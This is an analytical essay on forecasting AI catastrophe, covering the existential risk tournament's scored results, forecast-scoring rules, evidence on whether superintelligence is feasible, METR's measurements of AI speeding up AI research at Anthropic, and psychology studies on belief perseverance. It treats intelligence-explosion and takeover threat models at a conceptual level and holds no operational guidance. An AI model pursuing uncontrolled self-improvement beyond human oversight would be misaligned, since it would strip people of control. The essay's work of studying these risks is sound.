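By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of them concerned what AI could do. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

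| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1 if the four outcomes were independent. But a general speed-up in AI makes all four more likely, so the real figure is much lower, though it still favours the experts.

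Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median predictions of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

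Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public. But the typical participant didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat extending the trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits simple rules.

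The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their long-range risk estimates. It had hoped that accuracy would show whose long-range estimates deserved more trust, but the most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest about the risks up to 2100.

Good forecasters disagree about the long range about as much as everyone else, so a good record doesn't favour either side, though this doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for the long range. One reason to expect this result is that the participants most and least concerned about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-range questions, and people who make the same predictions get the same scores. A reader of the institute's announcement adds that Samotsvety and Metaculus, which both did very well in Alexander's own forecasting contests, give higher estimates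 of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. Although these are only two cases, they are enough to reject the simple rule that better forecasters worry less.

### Task lengths and the Riemann hypothesis

The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel, LEAP, has supplied two more checks. The first uses a measure from the research organisation METR of the longest software tasks an AI can complete with 80% success, where length is the number of hours a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the record at the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

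On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median forecast had been exceeded in less than three weeks. For the experts' median forecast to be right, the record could rise by only another 18 minutes in the remaining seven months or more.

The same survey gives a reason not to conclude that experts are the people to trust on AI. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the median expert gave the same chance for 2030. In 2022, the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts.

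The second check concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems of which people had solved only one. In 2025 LEAP's members estimated the probability that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. For 2030, the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. For 2040, Murphy and colleagues report an expert median of 60%, with a quarter of experts below 30% and a quarter above 81%.

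An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six remaining problems, followed in November 2026. The answer for 2027 will still almost certainly be "no". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems, recognises the solution. Before then, the solution must appear in a suitable publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. If AI only assisted, five specialists must also agree that its part was original, important and probably impossible without it.

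Under its two-year rule, the Clay Institute can't recognise the proof before late 2028. It recognised the one earlier solution, of the Poincaré conjecture, seven years after publication, and a similar delay now would make the answer for 2030 "no" as well. Mayland had noticed the rule and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2% will get an excellent score. Someone who foresaw the proof but missed the rule and said 60% for 2027 will get a bad one, despite understanding AI progress better than most of the panel.

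For the same reason, we can't tell how wrong the 20% for 2030 was. One panellist might have given AI a 50% chance of finding a proof in time and the Clay Institute a 40% chance of recognising it by the deadline. Another might have given AI a 20% chance of finding a proof and had no doubt that it would be recognised in time. Both would have answered 20%, but the November proof would have surprised the second much more. The experts who gave less than 30% for 2040 can less easily attribute their low forecasts to slow recognition, since even a seven-year wait would end well before then.

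### Accuracy at five, ten and twenty-five years

All these checks cover four years or less. Estimates of AI catastrophe often run to 2100, and very few forecasts that far ahead have been scored. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, written for the funder Coefficient Giving in 2019, looked at past forecasts of ten years or more and found little to learn from them, because they were often vague, hard to check or given without a stated level of confidence. For example, a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 can be checked, but it came without a probability, so we can't grade its author's confidence.

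*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study by Fye and coworkers in which about 38% of technology forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more. Fye and coworkers counted a forecast as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the predicted wait. The long-range forecasts did worse even though this rule gave them much more room for error. A technology predicted in 20 years could arrive any time between years 14 and 26, while one predicted in five years had a window of only three years.

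The best evidence on probabilities comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research gave rise to the term "superforecaster". In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and other well-educated people which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked which borders would change. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022.

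Forecasts about both nuclear weapons and borders were less accurate the further ahead they went. The average Brier score worsened by about 0.002 per extra year on nuclear weapons and 0.005 on borders, or by about 0.04 and 0.10 between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts. Specialists did better than the other forecasters only on nuclear weapons. When they said that a country would more likely than not get the bomb, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

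So forecasting 25 years ahead isn't always hopeless, contrary to what some sceptics had claimed. But Tetlock and colleagues caution that this proves little. They had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country, and they deliberately chose questions about things that change slowly and for known reasons. The arrival of superintelligence looks more like the questions they left out.

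They also asked in 1997 about nuclear war, and specialists on nuclear weapons gave it a 5% chance within 10 years, while the others gave it 13%. There was no war, so the specialists got better scores. If there had been one before 2007, they would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. Any group that gives a disaster a lower probability than the rest will have the better record until the disaster happens. For the next 100 years the two groups gave almost the same answers, 40% and 42%, so knowing who had done better over 25 years didn't help in choosing a number for the century.

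### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Forecasters who understate rare dangers can have records that look better than they should. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the opposite problem, in which a forecaster greatly exaggerates rare dangers and nobody can tell.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each predict a different set of events. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and both forecasters know every one of them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event whose real chance is one in a million. F is therefore the better forecaster, but they calculate that we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of seeing F ahead under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score.

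The numbers are so large because G's fault hardly affects the score. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and on those events G's expected Brier score is worse by at most 0.01², or 0.0001. Luck affects the score far more, since a forecast of 70% that matches the true probability scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Much of that luck comes from giving F and G different events. If both forecast the same events, good and bad luck would mostly cancel, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. If we tested them only on events with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. G would give each event a 1% chance, which implies that about ten would happen, but we would expect only about five. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore exaggerate when they call the fault undetectable, since an insurer with good records of floods and factory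 fires could find it.

That wouldn't make estimates of AI catastrophe trustworthy, though. The tournament has 38 answers so far, far short of 1,000, and most of them aren't about rare events. Even a forecaster who passed the test on floods and fires would have shown skill only with floods and fires. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody would start preparing.

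They also argue that the logarithmic score's infinite penalty for a mistaken 0% pushes people towards high estimates, so a forecaster who is unsure should choose the top of their range. This is only partly right. Suppose someone thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. They get the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. That is proportionally much closer to the top of the range than to the bottom, but the score hasn't distorted their estimate, because 0.5% is their actual credence and the figure they should act on.

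### From AI progress to AI catastrophe

In the AI forecasts that have been scored, forecasters mostly expected slower progress than occurred, so someone who relies on a pooled forecast of what AI will be able to do has a reason to expect it sooner. It is hard to say how much sooner. Epoch AI found that forecasts for several tests in 2025 were close. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, and adjusting a forecast they have already corrected will overshoot.

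The superforecasters were more wrong than the experts about AI progress, but this doesn't show that the experts' 3% estimate of extinction is nearer the truth. An estimate of extinction depends on whether very capable AI will arrive and on what it would do. The Olympiad result is evidence about whether such AI will arrive, but very little evidence about what it would do.

The tournament's organisers collected figures that let us separate the two. In a survey afterwards, they asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as much as if it could, would exist by 2070. The medians for extinction by 2100 changed like this:

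| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Without the assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

If the superforecasters were completely wrong to doubt that AGI would arrive, correcting that mistake would more than quadruple their estimate. The experts' estimate would rise too, and would still be six times as high. Most of the disagreement is about what happens after AGI exists, which none of the 38 answers tested.

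Faster progress can still matter to the second question, because it leaves less time to make AI safe. The median LEAP expert gave a much higher chance of catastrophe if progress was rapid than if it was slow. People whose low estimates depended on slow progress should raise them now. People who thought that even very capable AI would be easy to control don't have this reason to raise theirs, and the misses don't show that they are wrong.

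Humanity's survival to 2100 wouldn't settle whose estimate to trust either. The superforecasters put the probability of survival at 99.62% and the experts put it at 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03. Extinction would favour the experts by about 8 to 1, but nobody would be left to use that evidence.

When forecasting records don't show which of two groups to trust, the groups' reasons have to count for more. Before seeing the tournament's results, Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, far above either group's estimate. He felt some pressure to defer to people with such good credentials, but McCluskey's account of the arguments they had used made him much less inclined to. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%. That seems a fair way to use the tournament, provided he would have read a participant's account just as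 critically if it had supported his own number.

A better test would use questions on which worried and unworried people expect different answers. In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from two sides to find events before 2030 that would most change their minds. One side gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the other gave 0.12%. The next large group of tournament questions also resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts' forecasts on the speed of AI by another factor of 9, but the dispute over what AGI does next will have changed little since 2022.

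## How much evidence is there that superintelligence is feasible?

When forecasting records can't show whose number to trust, people have to look at the evidence behind the numbers. What counts as evidence for superintelligence depends on what someone means by "feasible". They may be making any of four claims:

- The laws of physics allow a superintelligence to exist.
- People could build one with money, energy and materials that they could realistically obtain.
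- People will build one by a stated date.
- It will arrive through rapid self-improvement, as AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn.

People can build a superintelligence only if physics allows it, and they will build one by 2100 only if they are able to. A coherent person might therefore be 97% confident that physics allows superintelligence, 85% confident that people could build it and 50% confident that they will do so by 2100, but could not hold these probabilities in the reverse order. Whether AI will rapidly improve itself is a separate question from whether superintelligence will arrive by 2100. Researchers might reach superintelligence by then through decades of steady work, or AI might not begin to improve itself rapidly until 2150.

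People arguing about AI often mistakenly use evidence for one of these claims to support another. For example, the human brain shows that matter can think, but it is not evidence of what will happen by 2035.

### What physics allows

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives two reasons to think a machine could match a human mind. One is that the brain, like every other organ, seems to consist of parts that follow physical laws. If people can simulate those parts closely enough, they can make a machine that behaves roughly as a person does. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster.

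Neither argument goes beyond human-level intelligence. To go further, Chalmers adds that human brains are unlikely to be near the limits of what physics allows. One reason is that transistors work tens of millions of times faster than neurons, according to the discussion of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of why people disagree about AI's future. A simulated brain that ran only 1,000 times faster than a real one could do a century of thinking in about five weeks. Chalmers doesn't count speed alone as intelligence, but a few thousand fast copies of the best scientists would far outperform any human at most cognitive tasks with a deadline.

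Some philosophers doubt that a machine could think. John Searle argued that even a simulation of a whole brain might have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence only by what a system does, since a machine that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. Roger Penrose argued that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can carry out. If so, people could perhaps build a machine that uses those processes too. Chalmers takes most seriously the objection that something non-physical affects how the brain works. He finds little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

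In an article for the think tank IEET, Massimo Pigliucci raises a different objection, that Chalmers, in a talk on the subject, refused to define AI or its superhuman versions. Chalmers's paper does define superintelligence, as AI that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse, but nobody has a scale for measuring such a difference. Chalmers also shows how to do without a scale by comparing systems on particular abilities, such as programming. People can tell which of two programs works better without a theory of general intelligence.

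Fisher and Severini count the possibility of non-biological intelligence among the questions that science can't settle. They may be right about whether a machine really understands anything, but people can test how well it performs.

There is considerable evidence from biology, neuroscience and computing that physics permits superintelligence, and very little against it. Someone who has never used an AI system could reasonably hold this position. The opposite position would be premature without some new discovery, such as a process in the brain that no machine can copy, or proof that the best humans are already close to the highest possible performance at most tasks. Humans have already reached that limit at some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, where a careful child can avoid losing to any opponent.

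### What people could build

Being physically possible doesn't make superintelligence feasible. A tunnel from London to New York is also physically possible, but nobody could afford to build one. Chalmers argues that people could build a superintelligence using an "extendible method", one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because improving how people conceive doesn't make their children more intelligent. Simulating a brain isn't clearly extendible either, since a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

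Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, so they are the right kind of system for this argument. But Chalmers also warned that every approach to AI had proved harder than its pioneers expected. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) explains why early success may not last. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry increased its research effort eighteenfold.

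If each improvement takes twice as much research effort as the one before, ten improvements would take 1,023 times as much effort as the first, and twenty would take about a million times as much. Nobody knows how many improvements remain before superintelligence, so Thorstad's examples are a good reason to doubt that reaching it would take little effort, but they don't show that it would take too much.

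In 2010 Chalmers thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The algorithms of 2026 have done things that no person had managed. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis published on LessWrong in December, found that 32 of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often had been solved in six months, during a run of AI results. Fewer had been solved from 1992 to 2025.

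These results refute the idea that AI can only repeat what people already know. They don't show that AI can outdo people at nearly everything, because most work can't be checked the way a mathematical proof can. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's explanation that developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works much better in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, than in writing or consulting.

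In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but when they had AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers on it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. METR found a similar weakness, according to an MIT Technology Review article that Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers didn't consider any of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

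Fisher and Severini quote a 2024 argument by the economist Daron Acemoglu that would explain this. He says that where nobody has good information about the right outcome, AI has to learn mostly from what people do, so it won't do better than they do. To answer him, AI would have to outperform people at something like running a school or choosing a research topic. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't count, because a proof is either correct or not.

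The Remote Labor Index suggests that the gap can narrow. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, and human evaluators decide whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. No computer can mark this work, so someone relying on Karpathy's explanation would not have expected such a fast rise.

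Still, a freelancer works from a client's brief, while a researcher has to decide which question is worth asking. Two other leading models also scored only about 21% in Anthropic's results, so almost half of the best score comes from one system's lead over them. Even a score of 100% would show only that AI had matched competent professionals, which is well short of far exceeding the best humans.

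There is now enough evidence that people could build a superintelligence to support a high credence, but most of it comes from tasks with checkable answers. The evidence is still too thin to conclude that developers only need more computing power and more of the same training, since that assumes these will also produce skill at open-ended tasks. Concluding that people could never build one is also premature, because nobody has identified an obstacle that more research couldn't remove.

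Open-ended work by AI would provide the most useful new evidence. The case for feasibility would be much stronger if reviewers began to accept papers in which AI had chosen the question, and other researchers found the results worth using. The case would be weaker if several more years of investment improved AI's proofs and programs but not its papers.

### By what date

Predictions of when machines will overtake people have a poor record. Chalmers notes that the statistician I. J. Good expected an "ultraintelligent" machine by 2000, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky once expected an explosion of machine intelligence by 2021. Fisher and Severini cite an earlier prediction by the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 used the growth of coal mining to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

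People who expect growth to level off make mistakes too. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis predicted that internet use would stop rising at about 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance by 2100 at somewhat over a half.

Fisher and Severini divide people who argue about AI's future into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Transformationalists disagree about whether the change is inevitable or only likely. Some skeptics offer rival forecasts, while others think nobody can usefully predict technology far into the future. Acemoglu, for example, limits his estimates of AI's effects to ten years, whereas the inventor Ray Kurzweil extends a single trend from the Big Bang to the 2040s. Knowing how AI works doesn't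 settle how far ahead people can predict.

Bostrom rejected trends like Kurzweil's and relied on expert surveys instead. Fisher and Severini suspect that the enthusiasm behind such trends also influenced the surveys, since about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey organisers had run.

Two founders of Google DeepMind now give much earlier dates for AGI than most members of forecasting panels do. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expected AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November Shane Legg gave a 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" would exist before 2028. Both know a great deal about how quickly AI is improving, and past forecasters mostly underestimated the pace of progress, so it would be a mistake to dismiss these views, though neither forecast was about superintelligence.

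Suppose Legg's 65% is right. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 25% chance of following AGI within five years should give at least a 16% chance to superintelligence by the end of 2032. Someone who thinks it has a 90% chance of following AGI in that time should give at least 58%. Most of the difference comes from their views about what happens after AGI, which Legg's number doesn't cover.

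Other forecasts extend trends in what AI can do. METR's best-known graph showed the length of tasks that AI can complete doubling every four months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates from this kind of trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At a success rate of 80%, the estimated task lengths are 33 times the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

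A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if task lengths in real work also doubled every four months, they would reach the estimated lengths about 20 months late. Naam finds that OpenAI's task lengths have grown more slowly than the trend predicts, so the delay would be longer. A delay of two or three years makes a big difference to a forecast for 2028 but very little to one for 2100.

Trends in AI's abilities cannot show by themselves when superintelligence will arrive, because people may decide to speed up or slow down its development. Chalmers predicts superintelligence only if no "defeaters" (disasters, loss of interest or deliberate prevention) stop it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the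 call, while Donald Trump and the head of the chip company Nvidia opposed it. But Fisher and Severini argue that companies and governments that believe AGI is inevitable will race to build it first, which makes it more likely to come soon.

There is little evidence for any particular date. People can assign probabilities to superintelligence arriving by 2030 or by 2100, and may need them to plan, but it would be premature to take the position that it will arrive by 2030 or that it won't arrive this century.

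Legg's forecast will soon provide a small test against a slower view, on which Minimal AGI has only a 10% chance of arriving before 2028. If Minimal AGI arrives by then, the evidence will favour Legg's view by 6.5 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence will favour the slower view by about 2.6 to 1. Neither result would settle the date of superintelligence, but either should shift people's credences.

### Rapid self-improvement

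Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Chalmers identifies the proportionality thesis as the assumption that matters most. It holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI were 10% more intelligent than the last, on some suitable scale, the 50th generation would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, where a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case, the total gain would never exceed about 21%, however many generations followed.

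Bostrom expresses the same issue as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom considers a case in which doubling a system's intelligence doubles the optimisation power and halves the recalcitrance, so the system improves four times as fast. In one version of this model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

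Thorstad doesn't claim this is physically impossible, but he argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom don't have it. Chalmers cites Alan Turing, who was perhaps not much better than the average person at designing machines but could design a computer when the average person could not. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available.

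Bostrom cites the steady doubling of computing power and assumes that the effort behind it stayed roughly constant. Thorstad points out that the doubling came to require eighteen times as much research, which suggests that chips became harder to improve.

Rapid growth also tends to stop. Thorstad cites a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing as it had been. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

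Another of Thorstad's arguments is weaker because it relies on chess ratings, which are a logarithmic scale. He notes that exponential increases in computing power have produced only steady gains in these ratings, and concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. But a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above, about a hundred times as much. Each equal gain in rating therefore multiplies the expected score ratio by the same factor. Whether intelligence is "exploding" depends partly on the scale, as Chalmers himself warned.

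Since 2024, better evidence has appeared about whether AI speeds up AI research:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times as much |
| Anthropic employees' estimates of their own speed-up, October 2026 | about 12 times |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that its model Claude led, August 2026 | 26% |
| Share of research tasks of two to four hours that OpenAI's agents finished unaided, October 2026 | 46% |
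| Anthropic's pace of progress on well-specified tasks, October 2026 compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 times |

Anthropic and OpenAI published the two percentages themselves. Anthropic's was below 1% in February, and OpenAI's was 23% in March. Both rose very fast, but they measure how much work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. Anthropic also cautions that its figure for code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality.

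The figure for Anthropic's pace of progress comes closest to the evidence that the argument about self-improvement requires. It comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published after about eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR treated the employees' estimates as very weak evidence. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised another survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

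Even if the employees were right, the company as a whole could still be only about twice as fast. This would happen if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45% unchanged. If AI made that 55% a thousand times faster, the company would still be only about 2.2 times as fast. Thorstad calls such an obstacle a bottleneck, and thinks a single bottleneck is enough to slow an intelligence explosion.

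METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but wasn't confident about this. It also noted that its measure may exaggerate the real improvement because the measure covers tasks that are easy to check. Kapoor and colleagues make the same criticism of most tests of self-improvement, although they take the possibility seriously.

People outside Anthropic can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most useful, because the company removed it from the published report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removal, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's account. Clifford would have allowed that if they had good reason to think METR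 was honest and well informed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

Some readers draw a much stronger conclusion from the report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though thezvi accepts that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. But people at Anthropic still use AI mainly as an assistant, and McCandlish reads the report as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

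Several theories would also predict a single doubling of the pace. It could be the start of an explosion or, equally, the steep middle of an S-shaped curve, in which growth speeds up and then levels off. Kurzweil and Modis have argued for years over which kind of curve describes technology. Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but thinks new ones keep taking over.

There is fairly good evidence that AI is helping to speed up AI research, but very thin evidence that this will lead to an intelligence explosion, so it would be premature to conclude that one is coming. It is also too early to conclude that diminishing returns will prevent one, because Thorstad's examples come from research by people, and nobody has yet seen AI do most of the work.

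METR could learn a lot by repeating its study in October 2027. Suppose computing power and the number of researchers hadn't started growing faster. If Anthropic's pace had risen from twice its old rate to 5 or 6 times, and AI was choosing and running most of the experiments, the proportionality thesis would look much more plausible. If AI was doing far more of the research but the pace was still about twice the old rate, that would be strong evidence of diminishing returns.

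## What are the dangers of committing too early, and of waiting too long?

People could learn a lot about self-improving AI from a repeat of METR's study in 2027, but only if they can still change their minds. Someone who has spent years arguing that an intelligence explosion is coming, or that it can't happen, may find this difficult. Psychologists have found that people struggle to give up even beliefs they formed minutes earlier.

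### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, reported two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. The students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters gave them false scores, which were 10, 17 or 24 out of 25 according to the web page *Belief Perseverance*. The experimenters then admitted that they had assigned the scores at random. The students accepted this, but those given high scores still rated their own ability higher than those given low scores rated theirs.

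Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, note that the false scores had less effect when the experimenters also explained how an impression can persist after the evidence for it is gone. In their own study of 439 people who had read false details about a video, a correction that named each false detail removed its effect, while a standard correction worked less well. The 1975 experiment doesn't seem to have been repeated in a large preregistered study, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data, but other experiments have found the same pattern.

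Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, found the same effect with a belief about the world instead of oneself. Stanford students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not. Half of the students read that the successful one took risks, and the other half read that he was cautious. Some students then explained in writing why risk-takers, or cautious people, make better firefighters. The experimenters admitted to most of the students that they had invented the cases and didn't know the true relationship. Everyone then predicted how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option in new situations.

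The table gives the predicted difference in percentage points from the second of two experiments, which had 10 students in each group. A positive number means students expected good firefighters to take more risks.

| | Read that the risk-taker succeeded | Read that the cautious man succeeded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned that the cases were invented | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Learned it after writing an explanation | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
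| Learned it without writing an explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

The gap shrank to 45% of its original size among students who wrote nothing, and to 84% among those who had written an explanation. It would have closed if the students had gone back to what they thought before. These percentages are rough because the groups were small, but the reason for the difference seems clear. An explanation such as "a cautious firefighter stands by while people die" doesn't include the two invented cases, so it still sounds convincing without them.

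Anderson and colleagues accept that keeping such a belief can be reasonable. The cases might have reminded a student of real firefighters, or of a cause that operates in real fires. But that can't justify the whole gap between the two groups, because the students were similar and the experimenters had assigned their opposite beliefs at random.

Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, ran a much larger test on the same subject. They asked 366 people, most of them in the UK, to rate the relationship on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that risk-taking made no difference. The average rating was 4.26 at first, 5.55 after people read about an invented study, and 5.10 after they learned it was invented, so about two thirds of the change remained. The test had no control group that answered the questions repeatedly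 without reading about the study, so some of the lasting change may have come simply from thinking about firefighters.

Siebert and Siebert then tried to reverse the remaining shift in the 251 people whose views were still higher than at the start. Warning people about this kind of bias moved the average about halfway back, as did asking them to write their own arguments for the opposite view. Having people read three ready-made arguments for that view moved the average from 5.40 to 3.87, just below that group's starting point of 3.99. This suggests that new reasons change people's minds more than the withdrawal of old evidence does. It doesn't mean that counter-arguments restore the right credence, since stronger ones might have pushed people well past where they began.

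People who argue about AI write many explanations. Suppose METR's graph of task lengths convinces someone that superintelligence is close, and they write an essay on why progress is bound to continue. If Naam is right that such trends greatly exaggerate what AI does in real work, the writer should become less confident. But they will probably still find the essay's reasons as good as ever. Anderson and colleagues also cite a 1977 experiment in which people who explained how an event could happen in a person's life came to think it more likely. Writing a detailed story in which AI takes over, or in which society adapts smoothly, might therefore make its author think that outcome more likely without any new evidence.

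### Answering before the others speak

The results of one experiment are more encouraging than its reputation suggests, though people often cite it as evidence that making a belief public fixes it even more firmly. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard adapted a famous test by the psychologist Solomon Asch, using 101 college students. Each student had the easy task of deciding which of three lines was as long as a given line. Before answering, the student heard three people secretly working for the experimenters agree on an answer, which was wrong on 12 of every 18 questions.

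Some students wrote down their own answer before they heard the others. The table gives the average number of times students copied the wrong answer over two rounds of 18 questions.

| | Face to face | Out of sight, pressing a button |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing first | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet that they kept | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Wrote on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 2.52 | 1.38 |

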